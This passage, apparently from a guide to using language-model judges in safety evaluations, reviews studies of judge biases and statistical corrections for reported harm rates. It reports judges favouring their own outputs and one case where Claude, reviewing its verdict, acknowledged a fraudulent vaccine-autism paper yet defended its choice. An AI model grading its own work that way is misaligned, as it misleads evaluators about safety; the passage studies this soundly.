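An evaluator can also name the bias and tell the judge to avoid it. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares giving this warning before the verdict with having the judge review its verdict afterwards. In the self-review, the judge receives its original verdict and a definition of the bias, reasons about whether the bias affected the verdict, and then uses that analysis to decide again.

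They tested Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B on seven biases, with 500 items for each. The test sets for position, length, majority opinion and emotional tone came from earlier work. For the other three biases, the researchers had a language model rewrite pairs of right and wrong answers. It gave the wrong answers invented citations, a confident tone or polished mathematical formatting, and made the right answers casual, hesitant or plain. The table gives results for four of the seven biases as percentages, in the order plain prompt, warning, self-review. The position figures are consistency across the two orders, and the rest are accuracy.

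| Test set | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 87.4 / 85.6 / 91.8 | 80.0 / 83.9 / 78.2 | 83.7 / 86.4 / 87.8 |
| Length | 94.0 / 95.2 / 98.6 | 95.0 / 94.4 / 95.8 | 76.4 / 75.4 / 91.6 |
| Formatting | 97.6 / 96.8 / 98.4 | 95.2 / 94.6 / 97.2 | 91.2 / 90.8 / 95.6 |
| Invented citations | 78.8 / 90.6 / 84.4 | 71.2 / 82.8 / 82.4 | 51.0 / 74.8 / 65.6 |

Self-review improved the score in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, all except position bias for gpt-oss-120b. But warnings lowered the score in 7 of the 21, including formatting bias for all three judges. Those formatting losses were only two to four items out of 500, so the warning more likely had no effect on formatting bias than made it worse.

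Warnings worked better than self-review against invented citations. Claude got 106 of the 500 items wrong with the plain prompt. The warning fixed 62 of them and self-review fixed 28. One item was about which link a 1998 paper on autism had confirmed, and Claude picked the answer asserting a link between vaccination and autism. Claude wrote in its review that the paper was fraudulent, but concluded that its choice was unbiased because that answer addressed the question more directly. The review prompt included an instruction to report bias only on clear evidence, which may have made Claude less likely to correct its errors.

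To check whether the judge was endorsing its own earlier verdict, Yin and colleagues also told Claude in some runs that the verdict came from a different model. The results changed by at most 0.8 points. Prompting Claude to review the verdict for "any systematic bias" worked nearly as well on some sets as naming the bias, but on length it reached 94.8%, compared with 98.6% when the prompt named the bias.

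These tests can't detect overcorrection. In the citation, confidence and formatting sets, the misleading feature is always on the wrong answer, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would score 100% on the citation set. In real use, that judge would also reject correct answers that had citations. To find out whether a warning makes the judge overcorrect, an evaluator needs a mirrored set in which the feature is on the right answer. The reported scores also don't separate errors caused by the misleading feature from ordinary mistakes, because the study doesn't report accuracy on the same items before they were rewritten.

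### A separate bias detector

A separate model can review the judge's verdicts for bias instead. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained detectors of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. For training data, they ran judges on ordinary items and on versions altered to invite a bias. If a judge was right on the original and wrong on the altered version, they labelled its verdict on the altered version as biased. A stronger model then wrote an explanation for each label, and the detectors learned from about 1,670 explanations that reached the correct label.

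In use, the detector takes the question, the answers and the verdict, writes an analysis, and classifies the verdict as biased or unbiased. If it is biased, the judge evaluates the answers again with the analysis as added input. This repeats until the detector finds no bias or the loop reaches a set limit. The 8-billion-parameter version of the detector added about 1.5 seconds per item.

With that version, the accuracy of eight judges rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points across the length, majority-opinion and tone sets. Most of this came from the length set, where the average gain was 37 points, but that set was extreme. The right answer was a bare number about two tokens long, and the wrong one was a worked solution averaging 139 tokens. The detector's analysis also compares the answers, so some of the gain may come from its help with the mathematics. GPT-4o's accuracy on this set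 rose from 71.6% to 76.4% when it was given only the detector's yes-or-no label, and to 91.2% when it was given the full analysis.

On existing benchmarks, the gains were much smaller. For length bias, the same 8-billion-parameter detector raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 69.1% on LLMBar and from 70.5% to 72.6% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons with objectively correct answers. With the 14-billion-parameter version, accuracy reached 79.2% and 77.3%. For position bias, GPT-4o's consistency rose from 54.4% to 61.0% with the smaller detector, but its accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.3%.

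Yang and colleagues also trained a version on labels without explanations. It did well on the original test set, but it had overcorrected, learning to treat any choice of a longer answer as biased. On a new test set in which the longer answer was always right, its accuracy fell to zero. The version trained on explanations remained accurate on the same set.

Even that version does not transfer reliably to biases it wasn't trained on. When Yin and colleagues applied the 8-billion-parameter detector to their three new biases, it lowered accuracy in 5 of 9 cases, while self-review raised it in all 9. The detector also made all three judges less consistent on position, a bias it had been trained on, and Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%. For recent judges, self-review looks like the better choice, and it needs no additional model.

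### Giving every answer the same format

Soumik recommends removing formatting differences before judging, or telling the judge to ignore them, but did not measure whether removal improves the judge's agreement with people. The simplest method is a script that strips headings, bold type and bullet marks from every answer. A language model can rewrite answers more thoroughly, but it may also correct mistakes, drop details or soften a harmful passage. An evaluator who uses one should have the same model rewrite every answer, and should check a sample against the originals.

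Formatting seems to sway judges mostly when the answers are close in quality, as they often are when two similar models are compared. Soumik's style pairs had the same content, so the judge had little besides formatting to choose by. In the formatting test by Yin and colleagues, one answer was wrong, and judges with a plain prompt still chose the right one in 91% to 98% of cases. The judges and tasks also differed between the two studies, so the results only suggest this pattern.

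### Separating self-preference from real quality

A judge that scores its own answers highly may be biased, or its answers may be better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human graders did, and an early Claude model gave itself a win rate 25% higher. They had too little data to conclude that this was self-preference, and noted that some judges favoured other models too. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that judges that were better at recognising their own news summaries favoured them more. Early tests of this kind did not compare the judges' preferences with independent evidence of which answer was better.

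*Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference by subtracting trusted reference scores from the scores a judge gives its own answers, which removes the credit those answers deserve. But a difference can remain without any favouritism, because a model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at grading answers to it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, isolated this effect. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer anyway. They then replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference:

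excess self-preference = P(judge votes for its own worse answer) − P(judge votes for another model's worse answer)

Over 37,448 evaluation pairs, this comparison removed an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. On the news summaries from the 2024 study, GPT-4 showed the opposite of self-preference. It voted for its own worse summaries about half the time, and for other models' worse summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. This result depends on another judge, GPT-5, which decided which summaries were worse. Some larger models still favored their own answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3-70B voted for its own wrong answers 65% of the time, 23 percentage points more often than for other models' wrong answers. Reasoning before the verdict reduced this self-preference for some judges and increased it for others.

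Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found stronger evidence of bias. Their judges decided whether an output met a specific criterion, such as containing no commas or passing a given software test, and a program supplied the correct verdict. For each judge they computed

self-preference ratio = false-pass rate on its own outputs / average false-pass rate on unrelated models' outputs

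where the false-pass rate is the share of failed criteria that the judge marks as met. On instruction-following tasks the ratio was above 1 for 11 of 12 judges, but clearly so for only two. On programming tasks it was 6 for gpt-oss-120b and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts there, so the ratio may compare two small rates. Difficulty did not explain it away: among outputs of similar difficulty the ratio stayed between 7 and 15, except in the easiest group, where GPT-5 passed none of its own failures.

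Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested for self-preference without using any text the judges had written. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, repeated this 30 times, and then scored all 300 selections without knowing which model had made them. Seven scored their own selections higher on average. The researchers then used a regression, broadly similar to the one Dubois and colleagues proposed, to adjust for each judge's harshness and the quality of each model's selections. After this adjustment, the ten judges still favored their own selections by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The difference fell to 0.003 points when the researchers excluded two judges that gave nearly every selection the same one or two scores.

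These results are compatible if much of the apparent favouritism comes from shared mistakes. A model that misreads a programming problem will write faulty code, and may misread the problem in the same way when it grades that code. With a list of story elements, it has no such mistake to repeat. The cause affects which fix will work, but makes little difference to the size of the error in a safety measurement. If a judge overlooks the failures of its own model family more often than those of others, its sensitivity is lower for that family, which then looks safer than it is.

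### Hiding authorship and changing the judge's family

Removing any statement of who wrote an answer is easy and has good support. In another experiment, Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had scored about equally and told it, sometimes falsely, that a selection was its own or came from another language model. The label "your own" raised scores by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale relative to the other label, whereas the true author made no difference. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another's. In a repeat of the test on research proposals, the "your own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered scores for feasibility. Evaluators should therefore check their prompts and transcripts for model names and for conversation formats that present the response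 as the judge's own earlier turn.

Even without author labels, a judge may recognise its own wording. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, replaced words with synonyms and paraphrased answers to disguise the author. This reduced the judges' preference for their own wrong answers but could not eliminate it, because a judge can still tell answers apart when they express different opinions. Rewording also can't correct a mistake that the judge shares with the answer, because the reworded answer still contains it.

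Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was much more severe when judges compared two answers than when they checked answers against separate criteria. Safety grading that scores one answer at a time already avoids the more severe bias. But specific criteria did not remove self-preference, and higher reasoning effort did not reduce it on the instruction-following tasks.

The remaining option is to use a judge from another model family. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) suggest reserving one model family for judging and keeping it out of every system under test. They warn that overlapping training data may preserve some of the bias. Training a model on the judge's outputs could have the same effect.

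An unrelated judge can also make larger errors than a related one. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with detailed grading criteria, Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's scores with a majority vote of five judges, adjusting for general leniency. GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 overrated GPT-5 by 1.9 points, while a small Qwen model underrated GPT-5 by 7.4 and a small Gemma model by 12.5. Replacing GPT-5 as the judge with either small model would have removed self-preference but increased the error. The evaluator needs to compare candidate judges' errors on each graded model, whatever family the judges come from. A panel of judges from several families can reduce self-preference further, but it costs more to run.

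### Do better probe results mean better agreement with people?

Tuning a judge on probe pairs requires no human labels, but Soumik's results give little support for assuming that a judge with lower bias scores will agree better with people. GPT-4o had almost no bias on the style and length probes, while Gemini Pro strongly preferred both markdown and padding. Yet with a plain prompt, the two had about the same agreement on MT-Bench (65.0% and 66.0%), and Gemini Pro was 10 points better on LLMBar.

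Within a single judge, too, agreement did not consistently rise as bias fell. The combined set-up raised Claude's agreement on MT-Bench by 11.5 points, but its style bias rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73, and its mild preference for shorter answers became a mild preference for longer ones. Reasoning cut Gemini Pro's style bias from 0.76 to 0.60 but barely changed its agreement on either benchmark. Reasoning also gave GPT-4o a preference for padding (from −0.04 to +0.26), but its agreement on LLMBar still rose by 3 points.

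One plausible reason is that probe pairs hold quality equal, so they show how a judge chooses when neither answer is better, whereas most real pairs differ in quality. A new prompt may also change how well the judge understands the task, and this can outweigh its effect on any one bias. Human labellers may share some of the judge's preferences, so removing a shared preference would make the judge agree with their labels less. Probe pairs are still useful for finding a fault and for checking that a model update hasn't introduced one, but showing that a fix made the verdicts more accurate requires human labels on real outputs.

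### Why agreement can rise while the average stays wrong

Even a real gain in agreement doesn't guarantee a better rate. For yes-or-no verdicts, let false alarms and misses each be a share of all responses. Then

disagreement with the human labels = false alarms + misses

error in the raw score = false alarms − misses

A fix can therefore improve agreement without balancing the two kinds of error. Suppose a new prompt cuts the false alarms in the running example from 95 to 48 and leaves the 10 misses unchanged. Agreement rises from 94.8% to 97.1%, but the raw score is still 6.9% when the true rate is 5%.

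Improving the judge can make the raw score less accurate. If one third of responses are harmful, the same judge's misses and false alarms cancel out, and its raw score is correct. A new prompt that catches every harmful response without changing the number of false alarms then raises agreement from 93.3% to 96.7%, but it also raises the raw score from 33.3% to 36.7%.

Something similar happened to Claude Sonnet 4 in Soumik's experiments. With the plain prompt, Claude marked 98 MT-Bench comparisons as ties and people marked 97, although they often disagreed about which ones. The combined set-up raised agreement from 58.0% to 69.5% but cut Claude's ties to 50. The first-listed answer won outright in 39.5% of people's verdicts, 40.3% of Claude's with the plain prompt, and 45.3% of Claude's with the combined set-up. Counting each tie as half a win hides the problem, because all three figures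 then fall between 51% and 53%.

The two formulas also imply that the raw score can't be off by more than the rate at which the judge disagrees with careful human labels. If they disagree on 1% of all outputs, the raw score is within one percentage point of the true rate. That is accurate enough when a jailbreak succeeds 40% of the time, but when the true rate of harm is one in a thousand, the raw score could be eleven times the true rate, or zero.

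## Removing length and style effects without human labels

An evaluator can estimate how much a judge's verdicts vary with length or formatting and subtract that amount from the reported result, instead of telling the judge to ignore these features. Most methods of this kind need only the verdicts and the answers, which every evaluation already has. But it is often impossible to tell from verdicts alone whether a judge prefers long answers because they are long or because they are better.

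### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each one, a GPT-4 judge compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4, and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that wordiness could easily change the win rate. Telling the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50.0% to 64.3%, while telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

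They dealt with this by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers model m on instruction i) = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ)

- θ is the strength of model m relative to the baseline.
- d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function limits the effect of very large differences.
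- φ is how much the judge's preference for model m depends on length.
- γ is the difficulty of instruction i, and ψ is how much that difficulty affects model m compared with the baseline.

The evaluator then sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all the instructions. This estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. For example, if the length term adds 0.6 for one instruction and the other terms add up to −0.4, the regression predicts a 55% chance of winning with the length term and 40% without it.

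With this adjustment, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three prompts. The adjustment also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena is a site where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. The comparison covered 38 models and had a p-value of 0.07, so the evidence for an improvement is suggestive. Rank correlation measures only how well the two rankings agree, not whether each win rate is right.

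### Why comparisons can't separate quality from length

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, examined a similar regression for ranking individual answers. It is a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a quality score and predicts each comparison from the difference between two scores. With terms for length and position, it is

log-odds that the judge prefers a to b = θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b) + κ

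where θ is an answer's quality, x is its length, c is the judge's length bias, and κ is its preference for the answer shown first, here a.

Now choose any number δ. Raise the quality of every answer by δ times its length, and lower the length bias by δ. The new log-odds are

(θₐ + δxₐ) − (θ_b + δx_b) + (c − δ)(xₐ − x_b) + κ

= θₐ − θ_b + δ(xₐ − x_b) + c(xₐ − x_b) − δ(xₐ − x_b) + κ

= θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b) + κ

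which is where they started. Every predicted comparison stays the same, so no set of comparisons can favour one combination of quality and bias over another. For example, suppose a judge picks a long answer over a short one 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. The long answer may be better by 1 and the judge unbiased. Or the short answer may be better by 0.5, with a length bias that adds 1.5 to the long one. The position preference does not have this problem, because the evaluator can show the same pair in both orders.

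Collecting more comparisons does not help. Xu and colleagues tested 48 pools of answers, using four open-weight judges and four pool sizes. For each pool, they refitted the qualities at a range of values for the length bias. The fit was equally good to four decimal places at every value, even in pools with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

Software will still return an estimate if the evaluator adds a prior, a starting assumption that qualities and biases are probably close to zero. The prior then determines the answer. Apart from a small adjustment towards zero, the estimate is

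c ≈ covariance of apparent quality and length / variance of length

where apparent quality is the score implied by the judge's verdicts before any correction. This is the slope of an ordinary regression of apparent quality on length, so the method treats the whole association between the two as bias. The result is right only if longer answers are, on average, no better than shorter ones.

### When the correction helps and when it hurts

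Xu and colleagues first tested the correction where this assumption was true by design. They built pools of 30 short overviews of the Moon, each made of six true or false statements, and defined quality as the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. About half the overviews also had an authoritative-sounding but empty clause after each statement, whatever their quality. The measure was top-k recall, here the share of the five best overviews that appeared in the judge's top five. Five cheap judges improved considerably:

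| Judge | Pools | Recall without correction | Recall with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The gains were statistically significant for Llama and Qwen. The other three judges had too few pools for the test to reach significance. A simpler method, which regresses the judge's quality estimates on length and keeps the residuals, did just as well.

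The correction didn't help seven stronger judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, because they had already found all five of the best overviews, though some of them graded only one or two pools. Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly preferred the shorter versions, and the correction lowered its recall from 0.93 to 0.87. Correcting for a bias that isn't there also lowers recall, which fell from 0.86 to 0.79 in a simulation with an unbiased judge.

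The correction also made results worse on two existing datasets in which length correlates with quality. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores, people tended to rate longer summaries higher, and the correction lowered recall from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, which has seven answers to each question, recall of the top two fell from 0.58 to 0.52. The SummEval result is the stronger evidence, because GPT-4 produced Nectar's reference ranking and may favor longer answers. In simulations, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between quality and length passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending mostly on how biased the judge was and how many answers were in the pool.

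*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) openly makes the same assumption for reward models, which score single answers and are mainly used to train other models. For each answer, the method estimates the typical score of answers of similar length and subtracts it from that answer's score. The paper tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Combined with a fixed penalty per character, the method raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 percentage points. Applied to the number of headings, lists and bold phrases instead of length, it raised accuracy by 1.86 points. These gains suggest that much of the reward models' preference for length was an error on that benchmark, but this may not hold elsewhere.

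### What the proof means for AlpacaEval

The proof applies when each item has its own quality score and one fixed length. In AlpacaEval, the items are models, and each model has one strength parameter but writes 805 answers of different lengths. The regression can therefore measure whether a model wins more often on instructions where its answer is long relative to the baseline's. These comparisons provide information about the length coefficient, so the proof does not rule out estimating it.

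The cause of the association is still an open question. A model may write more when it knows more, in which case its long answers win partly because they are better. In an extreme example, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping in full only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed to shortness the losses that missing content had caused. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

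In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) compared length-controlled win rates with human judgments. They gave GPT-4 three different prompts and compared its answers with the usual AlpacaEval baseline. A second comparison, called AdapAlpaca, used a baseline answer from the same 200-word length band as the answer under test. The table gives win rates as percentages.

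| Prompt | Usual baseline: people | Usual baseline: judge, raw | Usual baseline: judge, length-controlled | Matched length: people | Matched length: judge, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

With the usual baseline, the raw win rates differed from the human ones by an average of 4 points, and the length-controlled ones by 16. Hu and colleagues conclude that length control is unreliable. But length control estimates what the win rates would be if the answers were equally long, so human win rates at matched length are a fairer standard. The length-controlled rates differ from those by about 6 points on average, while the judge's raw win rates on matched answers were within about 1 point. Matching the answers beforehand, if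 possible, is therefore a better way to compare them at equal length, and it also needs no human labels.

The large difference between the two human columns shows that people also preferred the more detailed answers. Votes on Chatbot Arena show a similar pattern. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added length and markdown terms to the regression that ranks models from human votes. Length had the largest effect of any style feature, and after the adjustment GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. They warn that length may correlate with real quality, for example when an answer includes the reasoning that led to it. A regression on the judge's verdicts can't determine whether a preference that people share with the judge is an error, so the evaluator has to decide.

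### Why length control doesn't suit harm rates

In safety tests, response length often correlates with the outcome being measured. A refusal may take one sentence, while usable instructions for making a weapon may take several pages. A judge that flags long responses more often could therefore be correct, and a method that treats the correlation as bias would then push the reported rate of harmful responses below the true rate.

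Length control estimates which of two chatbots would win if both wrote answers of the same length. That may help a developer choose between them, but a safety tester usually wants to know how often the model's actual responses were harmful. If a judge wrongly flags long but harmless responses, the tester needs to know how many, and can't work that out from the lengths alone.

### Using a few trusted labels to decide

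For rankings, Xu and colleagues propose using a small set of trusted comparisons, labeled by people or a stronger judge, to decide whether to correct for length. The evaluator fits the model with and without the length term, and uses the corrected version only if it agrees with the trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected one.

The test used 60 pools from five judges, with 100 random sets of labels drawn for each pool. With 10 or more labels, the rule never turned the correction on where length was a real sign of quality. Since there were only 60 independent pools, the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. With 5 labels, the rule made two mistakes in 6,000 decisions.

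The rule was much worse at turning the correction on where it would help, doing so in 34% of cases with 10 labels and 59% with 40. Average recall in those pools was 0.76 with 40 labels, compared with about 0.61 with no correction and 0.85 with the correction always on. Forty labels from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's comparisons for one pool. An evaluator can reuse the decision for later pools, but only while the relationship between length and quality stays the same. If the strong judge also favors long answers, its labels could lead the rule to apply a correction that people would reject, or to leave out one they would want. A consensus of several judges carries the same risk.

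Researchers can also use trusted labels to estimate the length effect directly. Xu and colleagues used the correct labels in LLMBar, the benchmark of superficially appealing wrong answers, to fit a correction for length and format. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the labels rose from 58% to 86% on one of the deliberately misleading subsets and fell from 94% to 93% on ordinary pairs. These gains required labels, so they don't show that the label-free version would have worked.

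### Showing the same content at two lengths

The other remedy is to create comparisons in which quality can't differ. The evaluator prepares a short and a long version of each answer with the same content, and gives both versions a single quality score in the model. When the judge compares the two versions, the quality terms cancel:

log-odds that the judge prefers the long version = c(x_long − x_short) + κ

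The formula applies when the long version is shown first. If the short version comes first, κ changes sign, so showing both orders separates the position preference from the length bias. If the judge picks the long version 73% of the time in each order, and the length difference counts as one unit, then c is about 1. The evaluator can use this value to correct comparisons between different answers.

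Xu and colleagues analysed the same verdicts with and without the shared quality scores. Without the scores, every value of the length bias again fit the verdicts equally well. Adding the scores made some values fit clearly better than others, even in the smallest pools, which had eight pairs of versions. In those pools, the best value in the tested range made the verdicts roughly 49,000 times as likely as the worst value did. The evidence was much stronger with 40 pairs.

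The estimate applies only to the kind of padding the evaluator used. GPT-4o-mini always preferred overviews with authoritative-sounding clauses, but Xu and colleagues found that judges penalised obvious filler. A coefficient estimated from one kind of padding may therefore be wrong for the longer answers that models write in practice.

Producing the two versions is also difficult when the answers are not built from ready-made statements, because a language model that changes an answer's length or strips out its formatting may change other features too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) therefore rewrites each answer twice, once to change the feature of interest and once to change it back. It then compares the two rewrites and ignores the original, so that both texts have been through the same rewriting model. In one example, a reward model gave a film review full of typos a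 score of −7.6 and gave both rewrites −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would have credited the change of feature with an improvement that came from corrected spelling.

This method found a much smaller effect of length on several leading reward models than a plain comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the length bias in earlier reports may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews in both directions cost about $60. The method assumes that rewriting introduces the same unwanted changes in both directions, which is doubtful for length because a model that shortens an answer may drop a detail that it can't restore when it expands the answer again.

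### Adjusting for a judge's preferred numbers

Judges that grade on a scale can also favour particular numbers regardless of the text. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, estimate this preference by asking the judge for random numbers:

1. Ask the judge for a random whole number within the grading scale, using ten different wordings, and average the probabilities that it gives to each number.
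2. For each score y, compute B(y) = log(1 / number of possible scores) − log(average probability of y).
3. During grading, add λ × B(y) to the judge's logit for y, the value that the model converts into a probability. The constant λ sets the strength of the adjustment.
4. Report the average of the possible scores, weighted by their adjusted probabilities.

If a judge gives a score of 3 on a five-point scale 40% of the time when it should do so 20% of the time, the adjustment with λ = 1 halves the probability of 3, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The adjustment requires access to the judge's probabilities, which not every commercial model provides.

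Asato and colleagues tested five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on four tasks. The table gives the average rank correlation with human scores when the random-number request also included the grading instructions. Including them usually worked better than leaving them out. The last column shows results for contextual calibration, an older method that measures the judge's preferences by having it grade an empty input such as "N/A".

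| Task | No adjustment | Random numbers | Empty input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 0.130 | 0.138 | 0.156 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.380 | 0.368 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.681 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.563 | 0.617 | 0.628 |

Most of the gain on sentence similarity came from Llama-3.1-8B, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The average for the other four judges rose only from 0.75 to 0.78. The method barely helped on chatbot answers, the task closest to most AI evaluations. Four of the five judges gave most answers a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, while people gave 4 most often. A judge can evidently favor different numbers when grading than when picking random numbers. The judges rarely chose 3 at random, so the adjustment made a score of 3 even more likely.

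The method also needs some human labels. Asato and colleagues chose λ using between 208 and 1,500 human-scored examples per task. Yes-or-no verdicts on harm would require labels too. The adjustment would add the same constant to the judge's log-odds of "harmful" for every response, which is equivalent to moving the threshold for flagging a response. A lower threshold catches more harmful responses but also raises more false alarms. Without human labels, the evaluator can't tell which threshold would bring the reported rate of harmful responses closer to the true one.

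## Correcting a reported rate with human labels

An evaluator with a calibration set can use either the Rogan-Gladen estimator or prediction-powered inference (PPI) to correct the reported rate. In the running example, both would bring the raw score of 9.25% to roughly 5% on average, but one method's results would scatter more widely around 5% than the other's. With a typical number of labels, the scatter can be as large as the original error. The comparisons below assume 200 human labels.

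### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

Rogan and Gladen published their estimator in 1978, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It starts from the raw-score formula. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

raw score = (1 − specificity) + true rate × J

and solving for the true rate gives

estimated true rate = (raw score + specificity − 1) / J

In the running example, the corrected rate is (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 5%. The numerator is the raw score minus the false-alarm rate. We divide by J because each extra percentage point of real harm raises the raw score by only 0.85 points.

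The evaluator has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and small errors in specificity change the corrected rate a lot. If the judge wrongly flags 5 of 100 harmless responses in the calibration set, the corrected rate is 5%. With 3 false alarms it is 7.2%, and with 7 it is 2.7%. With 10 it is below zero, because the measured false-alarm rate is then higher than the raw score.

Three estimated quantities go into the formula, and each contributes some of the uncertainty. A small error in the raw score changes the result by 1/J times that error. For specificity the multiplier is (1 − true rate)/J, and for sensitivity it is −(true rate)/J. Squaring the multipliers and adding up the three variances gives

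variance = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + t² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

where r is the raw score, t the true rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The judge has graded n responses, and people have labelled m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful ones. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

With 100 labels from each class, the three terms in the running example are 0.000042, 0.000429 and 0.000002. Their sum divided by J² is 0.00065, so the margin is 5.0 points and the evaluator can report only that the true rate is between 0% and 10%. Uncertainty in the specificity estimate accounts for about nine tenths of the variance. Grading an unlimited number of responses with the judge would reduce the margin only to 4.8 points.

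### Dividing the labels between harmful and harmless responses

An equal split is wasteful here, because the 100 labels on harmful responses reduce an error that was already tiny. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the labels when sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/r − 1) × √[(1 − Sp) / (1 − Se)]

The evaluator first labels a small pilot set, for instance ten responses of each kind, to estimate the two error rates roughly. In the running example the ratio is 9.8 × 0.71, or about 7, so the rule gives a split of 175 labels for harmless responses and 25 for harmful ones. Because the true rate is unknown, the rule uses the raw score, which overstates how common harm is. The exact optimum is closer to 186 and 14, but the difference is unimportant because the margin is between 3.9 and 4.0 points anywhere in this range. It is 3.9 with 180 harmless and 20 harmful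 responses.

A random sample of 200 would contain about 190 harmless and 10 harmful responses, which is close to the best split. So when harm is rare, an evaluator who plans to use Rogan-Gladen gains little from looking for extra harmful examples.

Lee and colleagues tested their intervals in simulations with a judge whose sensitivity was 0.9 and specificity was 0.7. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true rates, each with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 labels, 100 from each class. Their 95% intervals contained the true rate in close to 95% of runs at every rate. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except near the rate at which that judge's errors cancel.

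They also used real people's votes from Chatbot Arena as the truth, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. For each of six older chatbots, they calibrated on a tenth of the votes and repeated the split 100 times. The intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. An interval 25 points wide around an estimated win rate of 50% runs from about 38% to 62%, so it could not show whether people preferred the chatbot or its opponents.

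### Prediction-powered inference

PPI doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. The true rate equals the judge's average minus the judge's average error, and the evaluator can estimate both:

PPI estimate = judge's average on unlabelled outputs − (judge's average − human average on labelled outputs)

The labelled outputs must be a random sample of the outputs under test, or carry sampling weights.

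Suppose the evaluator labels 200 of the 2,000 responses at random and finds 12 harmful ones, slightly more than the 10 expected. The judge flagged 11 of those 12 and 11 of the 188 harmless ones, so it flagged 11% of the sample, while people marked 6% as harmful. That is an overestimate of 5 points. The judge flagged 163 of the other 1,800 responses, or 9.1%, so the PPI estimate is 9.1% − 5% = 4.1%. Rogan-Gladen gives 4.0% from the same labels.

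Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of both methods. For PPI it can be written as

variance = r(1 − r)/n + (d − b²)/m

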